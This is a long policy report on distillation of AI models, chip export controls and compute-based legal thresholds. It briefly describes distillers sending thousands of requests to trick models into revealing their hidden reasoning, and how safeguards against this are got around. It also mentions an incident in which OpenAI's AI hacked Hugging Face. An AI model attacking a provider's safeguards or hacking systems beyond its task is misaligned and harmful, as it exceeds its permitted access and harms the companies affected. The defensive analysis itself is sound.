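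A useful dataset can be much smaller than those in these campaigns. Reuters describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. At 2,000 tokens each, those examples would take up 86 MB. Anthropic also found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

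However, the student model must already be strong. If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February averaged 2,000 tokens, they total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The imitators had to get the rest of their data, as well as their chips and engineers, elsewhere.

The most specific public accusation also concerns a late stage of training. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*), and the September advisory repeated the charge. Anthropic announced Fable 5's safeguards around June, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Fable's answers could therefore have shaped only the last weeks of work on K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

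Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 date for releasing its next large model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If that is right, Z.AI's schedule depended partly on access to the outputs of American models. In the same week, though, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it based on an earlier 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger. That would be the kind of progress that the people close to Chinese developers described.

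The evidence suggests that distillation is a fast and cheap way to turn a strong base model into a good reasoner or programmer. That is a large benefit, but it doesn't justify calling distillation the core of a strategy that also involves training models with trillions of parameters.

Distillation threatens proliferation control whichever side of this dispute is right. Anthropic reported that a model distilled from a leading one can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Refusing dangerous questions is therefore not enough to stop the related abilities from spreading. The safeguards that make the original refuse do not carry over to the distilled model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports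 that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers training defence systems on the outputs of American models.

### Hiding the reasoning

Since the worked solutions are the most valuable part of the answer, developers can choose to show customers a summary instead. This makes imitation less effective but doesn't prevent it. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on summaries still scored nearly 72%. Imitators also try to trick the model into writing out its reasoning. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

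Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. One defence, which Anthropic calls "preserved thinking", stops new customers from editing the record of a conversation, as distillers had done in repeated attempts to extract protected reasoning. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

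A 90% to 99% cut in extraction may still leave enough to train on. The Alibaba campaign collected about 58 billion tokens at the assumed length, so the same effort would now yield between 0.6 billion and 6 billion. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which were enough to train its student models, come to 1.6 billion tokens at that length. Anthropic's figure also leaves out extraction it fails to detect, conversations that labs buy from resellers, and answers they collect from other developers' models.

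The defences have drawbacks for legitimate users. Some developers had to update their software to work with preserved thinking, and customers who see only a summary have less information for checking an answer. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, to make repeated attempts expensive. A customer who triggers one of these safeguards by mistake therefore pays without getting an answer.

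Anthropic says it has also given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $25 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $25 million. A developer that does nothing keeps that income, and distillers can move to whichever provider has the weakest defences. Anthropic has therefore urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

### Identity checks and rate limits

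Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that imitators abused most. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, but proxy services get around them with false identities, stolen payment cards and access keys taken from customers. Banning a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner until the company issues a new one.

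A uniform limit on requests would have to be very low to stop a large network. The Alibaba campaign made 26 exchanges per account per day, so it could have continued under a daily limit of 30, even though that limit would frustrate many paying customers. Under a limit of 13, the operators could have kept the same volume by doubling the number of accounts. Anthropic instead tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. This spares most customers but works only after Anthropic has identified the account.

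Companies could find networks faster by sharing information with each other, since one operator may use several providers at once. The three agencies recommend this, but American developers worry that it could break antitrust law. Just Security argues that narrow sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but that without official guidance company lawyers will keep it slow and limited.

Keeping a model off the general market is the strongest protection against distillation, but it excludes most potential customers. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations.

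### Altering the answers

The agencies also advise developers to subtly change their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful for training. An imitator who doesn't notice might spend weeks training on spoiled data. But the agencies report that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A change too small to notice may also do little harm to the student model.

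Altering the answers to suspected distillation requests is risky when most traffic is honest. Suppose a detector catches 90% of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If one request in 100 is for distillation, about 10% of the flagged requests are honest. If only one in 1,000 is, more than half are honest. Those customers would get worse answers without knowing it, so they couldn't complain as they could if their requests were openly blocked.

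When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said it would make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without notifying them, by altering their prompts or steering the model's internal calculations. Willison (2026) noted in June that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its safeguards against distillation, by contrast, were visible to the user.

### Testing whether one model learned from another

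Anthropic identified the campaigns from account records. Such records can show that a company collected answers but not that a particular model learned from them. To show that, someone would have to test the model itself.

A developer can hide a statistical signal in the teacher's text. Wherever two words would serve equally well, the developer's software slightly favours one according to a secret rule. Suppose a student trained on this text picks the favoured word 51% of the time, while an unrelated model picks it 50% of the time. Over 40,000 such choices, the student would pick the favoured word about 20,400 times instead of 20,000, four standard deviations above chance. The developer can run this test on the student's answers without access to its weights.

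Rewriting the answers before training would weaken the signal. A positive result would also not show how the text reached the student, since people post chatbot answers online and every developer trains on web text. For the same reason, a model that identifies itself as Claude was not necessarily trained on answers taken directly from Claude. Such a test could support a case built on account records, but would rarely be enough by itself.

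### Terms of use, H.R. 8283 and the Entity List

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid this without permission. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms, but a lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to them.

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that described foreign distillation campaigns as a threat. The administration promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties.

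The main bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, would go further. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign companies behind such campaigns and the networks that supply them with accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also freeze their property in the United States but would not have to. Just Security's analysis defends this discretion because it would let the government bargain with a company, which could avoid the penalty by stopping its campaign.

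The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April, a week after its introduction, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It has not become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it doesn't pass both houses before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

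Critics say that the bill defines extraction too broadly and relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will. They propose limiting the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and requiring a public summary of the evidence behind each listing, according to 何 (2026) in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The narrower definition would cover the campaigns that Anthropic described but not ordinary research. The demand for published evidence is also reasonable, given the errors in the September advisory.

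*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another proposal, a bipartisan bill from October that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence budget bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, along with "derivative models" that others make from them by distillation or quantization. To enforce the ban on derivative models, officials would need a reliable way to tell whether one model descends from another.

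The government could act without a new law by using the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which American companies may not send controlled technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that by June 2026 the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that Washington was abusing the list to suppress Chinese companies (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, Global Times, 2026).

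Zhou found that the government had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October. On 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to its export blacklist, but the reason was the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A listing over distillation would make it harder for a company to get chips and American cloud services. The company would still have the answers it had already collected, and it could continue to buy new ones from proxy services.

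## Chip export controls when models need less hardware

Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and training a new model takes far more chips. The United States therefore limits its rivals' access to the fastest AI chips. Compression greatly reduces the hardware needed to run one copy of a model, but has much less effect on the hardware needed to train a leading model or serve millions of users.

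### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure of a chip's speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

NVIDIA's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China until January, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads its own memory, below 6,500 GB per second. An exporter may ship at most half as many of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and an independent American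 laboratory must test the chips first. The bureau still presumes it will refuse licences for faster chips.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country, as the developer whose engineers flew hard drives to Malaysia did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, counted across linked data centres. That equals about 760 H200s. The Malaysian data centre's 300 servers would have had about three times that computing power if each held eight chips as fast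 as an H200.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer has an American parent company. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The stated aim is to keep rivals from training or running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

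### Training a leading model and training a student

The November threshold is useful for comparing different kinds of training. If each of the 760 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. The first two rows of this table use estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

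| Task | Operations | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter student, including running its teacher | 1.4 × 10²³ | 5 days |
| Repairing a heavily compressed trillion-parameter model | Under 10²¹ | Under an hour |

A company that stayed below the threshold would take too long to train a model like GPT-5 but could train one like Kimi K2.5. However, its researchers would also need chips for experiments before the final run. Any limit loose enough to allow ordinary business would also allow a company to train a small student model, because doing so takes so little computing power.

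Low-precision arithmetic also allows more operations per second at a given TPP. An H200 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same either way because the formula multiplies speed by bit length. A developer who learns to train at 8 bits instead of 16 could therefore do up to twice as much computation within the same legal limit.

### Memory for one user, arithmetic for millions

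To run a model at a reasonable speed, the operator has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The table divides file sizes by the 80 GB of memory on a common data-centre accelerator and by the 32 GB on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card.

| Model | Weights | 80 GB accelerators | 32 GB gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 16 bits | 60 GB | 1 | 2 |
| 30 billion parameters, 4 bits | 15 GB | 1 | 1 |
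| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 | 63 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 20 | 49 |
| Kimi K3, volunteers' copy at under 1.7 bits | 580 GB | 8 | 19 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs working memory. For every token of a conversation, it stores numbers that it uses to generate later tokens. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 of them per token, or 131 KB at 16 bits each. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes up 13 GB, more than three times as much as the model's weights at 4 bits. Quantizing the weights does not reduce this working memory. Developers can quantize the stored numbers too, or design models that store fewer of them, but each additional user or agent still needs separate working memory.

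A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all of its parameters because the router may send the next token to any expert. Computing each token, however, takes only about two operations per active parameter. For a trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active, that is 10¹¹ operations per token. Serving one user 50 tokens per second therefore takes 5 × 10¹² operations per second, barely 1% of what a single H200 can usefully do, but the 4-bit weights alone require seven 80 GB accelerators.

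For a single user, the speed usually depends on how quickly the hardware can read the weights. For each token, it has to read the example model's active parameters, which take up 25 GB at 4 bits. A server with an ordinary processor and no AI accelerator can read about 460 GB per second from main memory, so it could generate at most 18 tokens per second. If the model used all of its trillion parameters for every token, the same server would generate less than one token per second. Someone who wants a single working copy of a large mixture-of-experts model may therefore not need a controlled chip, if they can accept slow answers.

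A large service needs far more chips. A million agents that each write 50 tokens per second would need 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is the full useful output of 12,500 H200s. The 760 chips allowed below the November threshold could support about 60,000 such agents. Real services need more chips per agent because they rarely keep them fully busy.

Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. If compression cut the computing needed for each token by a factor of ten, but a reasoning model wrote 50 times as many tokens before answering, each answer would need five times as much computing. Something like this appears to be happening. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, yet its *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.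 A study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, and companies were still buying more chips.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Before most of these developments, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described why efficiency helps both latecomers and leaders. Their model has two steps. Money buys a number of operations, depending on the price of hardware, and those operations produce a level of performance, depending on the quality of the algorithms:

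performance = f(g(investment))

Here g converts dollars into operations, and f converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so those with the largest budgets gain abilities nobody had before.

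The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI hardware doubles in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Over four years, those rates together would cut costs by a factor of about 160, close to the observed 200. At the same rates, a developer with $10 million would need about 3.6 years to match what one with $1 billion can do today, though the richer developer could by then be just as far ahead.

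The theory predicts a persistent gap only while there is still something to gain from better performance. Once the leaders approach a ceiling, as they did years ago in recognising handwritten digits, further efficiency mainly helps others catch up. A model that is already good enough to help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous because a better one exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues hoped that leaders could use their better models to build defences first, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do, but warned that attackers may have a large advantage in biology.

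Their model also assumes that everyone trains their own AI models. They recognised that a leader who releases a model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training entirely, and called this irreversible proliferation. Theft has the same effect, and distillation lets others skip part of the cost.

### How long the lead lasts

Small models show both effects. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on an index of general ability, one point above OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Its weights fit on the card only after quantization, which may lower the score slightly.

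Frontier models had also improved in the meantime. In September 2024, o1-mini led the index with 43 points, and the best model small enough for the card, Qwen2.5-32B, had 26. By the end of July 2025, Grok 4 led with 68 and the small Qwen3 had 53. The top score among small models had risen by 27 points and the overall top score by 25, so the gap shrank only from 17 points to 15.

Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Its estimate is also more than a year old. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would be able to run a model as good as GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was not the best model available, so this forecast implies a longer lag behind the frontier than Epoch found.

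The lag is shorter for open-weight models of any size. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each major release, the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
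| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. It was 93 days behind by then, and the lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open model. These figures probably understate the gap, because closed developers often have stronger unreleased systems.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in the comparison, was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking skills. The private tests and hacking scores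 are better guides to proliferation than the general indexes, so six months or more is a more realistic estimate of the lag than two months.

The trend is unclear. Epoch's average grew slightly, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the length of tasks that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up.

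Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August, even though GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, as they did in image recognition, an 11-fold saving would take more than two and a half years. Better algorithms for language models may explain the difference, as may distillation from stronger models, or the estimate of GPT-5's training compute could be wrong. But if that estimate is roughly right, a limit on chips delayed this level of ability by less than six months.

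### When anyone can download the weights

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone who can assemble the hardware can use the model without supervision. Its predecessor, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 20 accelerators as released, and volunteers have shown that a heavily compressed copy fits on eight. At an illustrative $3 per accelerator per hour, renting 20 costs $60 an hour. A criminal group could afford that, and it would go unnoticed under export rules aimed at hundreds of chips.

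Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made. Most of the skill evidently came from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot had every reason to keep.

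The remaining reduction may not last either. Anyone with the weights can train an adapter on the missing material, and there are plenty of public texts about hacking. They would need enough hardware to hold the model during training, which is more than they would need to run it but far less than they would need to make a new one.

Even a model that trails the frontier can do damage cheaply. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after developers publish a fix but before users receive it. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Chip controls are unlikely to prevent a use this cheap.

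### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the US tightened its controls. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the current flow, because both predate the 2026 rules and smugglers have reason to hide their sales.

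The wide range of estimates matters less for small users than for large ones. Eight chips can hold a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model with some working memory, and even the lowest estimate is more than a thousand times that number. But whether a developer could train a frontier model depends on the true number. If 140,000 smuggled chips all worked together at the rate assumed above, they could do the estimated computation for GPT-5's training run in two weeks, while 10,000 would take more than six months. In practice, smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, who may lack the fast connections needed to combine them.

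EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore. The new licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries should make such diversion harder. But smuggling a few chips in luggage will remain easy, and compression makes such small quantities more useful.

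### Does compression defeat chip controls?

Those who think compression weakens chip export controls can point to China's use of distillation. In a November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation could undercut the controls, because Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of American models instead of building everything themselves. A Chinese company then benefits from the computing that went into the American model, even though it could not have bought the chips to do that computing itself.

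Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of Chinese progress than many in Washington believe. DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot developed its own methods for coordinating groups of agents. In Fedasiuk's view, ending the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. This weakens the claim that distillation defeats chip controls, but the controls still face the same problem, because efficiency gains that Chinese developers make themselves get around a shortage of chips just as well.

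The first argument for scale is that computing power helps developers do the research that leads to a new model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls a shortage of computing power a huge handicap, partly because it makes experiments harder to run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. As AI agents do more of the research, a developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many agents, and each improvement in efficiency adds more to its total output than to that of a developer with fewer chips.

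If scale matters so much, closed models' lead over open ones should have grown. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that it did not, given how much more computing power the developers of closed models have. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, so the standard tests may understate the lead. Open models' longer lags on private benchmarks support this explanation.

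These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy as many chips as they wanted. The lag might have disappeared or stayed much the same. The arithmetic gives stronger grounds for thinking that controls on hundreds or thousands of chips can still limit who trains the largest models and who runs millions of agents. Compression makes those chips more valuable to whoever has them. But once a model's weights are available, the same controls can't keep an ability from someone who needs only one copy of the model.

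For abilities that are dangerous even in a single copy, chip controls can therefore only delay the first rival or open developer who reaches them. A six-month delay would be valuable if software companies used the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws in their products. It would be worth much less against a biological threat, because developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment can take longer than that.

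## Legal thresholds set by model size or training compute

Laws that put duties on AI developers, such as testing a model or reporting accidents, have to specify which models they cover. Lawmakers have mostly used the model's parameter count or its training compute, which a developer knows before release. Quantization changes neither number, while distillation can produce a capable model with low values for both.

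### The rules and their current status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, applied to "dual-use foundation models", which had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". The order didn't specify whether 10 billion were enough. The models also had to either perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify to do so. Until the Commerce Department set detailed criteria, developers had to report only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

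A few days before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security had created classification 4E091, an export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and required a licence to send their weights to most foreign companies outside a group of close allies. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer could download something better. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

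The EU's AI Act, which is still in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other evidence including its parameter count, test results and number of users.

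Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines also use 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose, a classification that brings lighter duties such as documentation. Under one of the Act's recitals, cumulative compute includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

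California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The law applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*) and places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

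New York's RAISE Act originally went further, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model distilled from one of them using more than $5 million of computing. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes this version, which the governor signed in December 2025. She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and copied California's approach, including the $500 million revenue test.

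Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A developer above a threshold has legal duties, but those duties may not cover an important event. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable under the EU's law.

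### Quantized copies, distilled students and adapters

None of these rules mentions quantization, so the table gives the most natural reading of their wording.

| Rule | Quantized copy | Distilled student | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | Covered, because the parameter count is the same | Covered only if it has tens of billions of parameters | Too small by itself |
| 4E091 (withdrawn) | Covered if the original was | Covered only if its own training reached 10²⁶ | Unclear |
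| EU AI Act | Covered if the original was | Covered if training it and generating its data took more than 10²⁵ | New duties only above a third of the original compute |
| SB 53 | Covered, but only the original developer has duties | Covered only if its own training exceeded 10²⁶ | Normally no new duties for an outsider |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California |

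Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, so changing the model's file afterwards cannot reduce it. Compute thresholds are therefore much harder to evade by quantization than an egress limit is. They also count each operation equally, however many bits it handles, so training at 8 bits instead of 16 gives a developer no legal advantage, although it would under the formula for chip exports.

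But a law can cover a model without imposing duties on everyone who handles it. The volunteers who compressed Kimi K3 to under 1.7 bits per parameter did not train it, so California's law would not make them frontier developers even if the original took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Similarly, under the EU's one-third rule, someone repairing a heavily compressed copy of the trillion-parameter mixture of experts from earlier examples would take on a developer's duties only above 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The repair would take under 10²¹, so the threshold is at least 2,000 times higher.

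A compute threshold can also miss adapters, because training one takes very little compute compared with the original run. The 2023 order partly addressed this by also covering large models that someone could "easily" modify to make dangerous. This put the duty on the developer of the base model, who had the resources to test it.

The governor vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training any adapter takes far fewer operations than that.

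### A worked example

Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes, by the usual formula, 6 × 30 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. This count is about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than 3% of California's threshold. It is the same whether the training text comes from the web or from the strongest existing model.

Including the compute the teacher uses to generate the text adds two operations per active teacher parameter for each token. The table compares a teacher with 50 billion active parameters to one with a trillion parameters, all of them active.

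| What the law counts | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Plus 15 trillion tokens from the teacher with 50 billion active parameters | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Plus 15 trillion tokens from the teacher with a trillion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Plus that larger teacher's own training on 20 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

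If the teacher wrote all of the text, it would need more than about 240 billion active parameters for the total to pass the EU's threshold. In practice, most students learn general language from ordinary text and use a teacher only near the end of training. Writing the roughly 1.6 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used for its students would take the smaller teacher 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is too little to show up in the table. The EU's decision to count synthetic data therefore matters for a developer that generates most of its training text, but has little effect on the kind of distillation that made DeepSeek's students good at mathematics.

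Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would put many more students over the threshold, including some that nobody wants to regulate. Even Alpaca's total would include all the compute OpenAI used to train its teacher. A fairer rule might count only a share of the teacher's compute, but there is no obvious way to set the share. Customers who buy answers from a closed model also don't know how much compute went into training it.

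New York's deleted clause avoided this problem by requiring only that the teacher be a frontier model and that the distillation cost more than $5 million. If an accelerator costs an illustrative $3 per hour and performs the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier, the 30-billion-parameter student would cost about $5.6 million to train, just enough for the clause to apply. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on 1.6 billion tokens would cost about $640. Restoring the clause would close part of the gap, but it would not cover cheap further training of a strong public model.

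### The case for counting operations

Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter defended compute thresholds in a 2025 paper, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They argued that training compute is easy to measure, tends to rise with a model's abilities and is known before release. Regulators can use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, without treating every model above the threshold as dangerous.

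A developer can calculate a model's size or training compute before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. A fixed threshold also lets the developer plan, whereas under a rule about "dangerous" models it would not know whether its model was covered until an official had examined it.

The threshold also exempts smaller companies. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a 2025 California Legislature analysis, stressed that it applied only to companies spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. At the prices above, 10²⁶ operations cost about $210 million, so the claim was reasonable. A university that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens spends about $90,000 on computing and does not have to report it.

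Compute thresholds work best for identifying the few companies that may produce an ability nobody has had before. Such an ability usually appears first in a model that took a great deal of computing, and that model's developer is in the best position to discover what it can do. Thresholds can serve this purpose even if they miss later copies of the model.

### Capable models below the thresholds

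Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training compute, which Epoch AI calls a gain in "software efficiency". Models trained with a fixed threshold's worth of compute therefore become more capable every year. At the rate seen in image recognition, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years.

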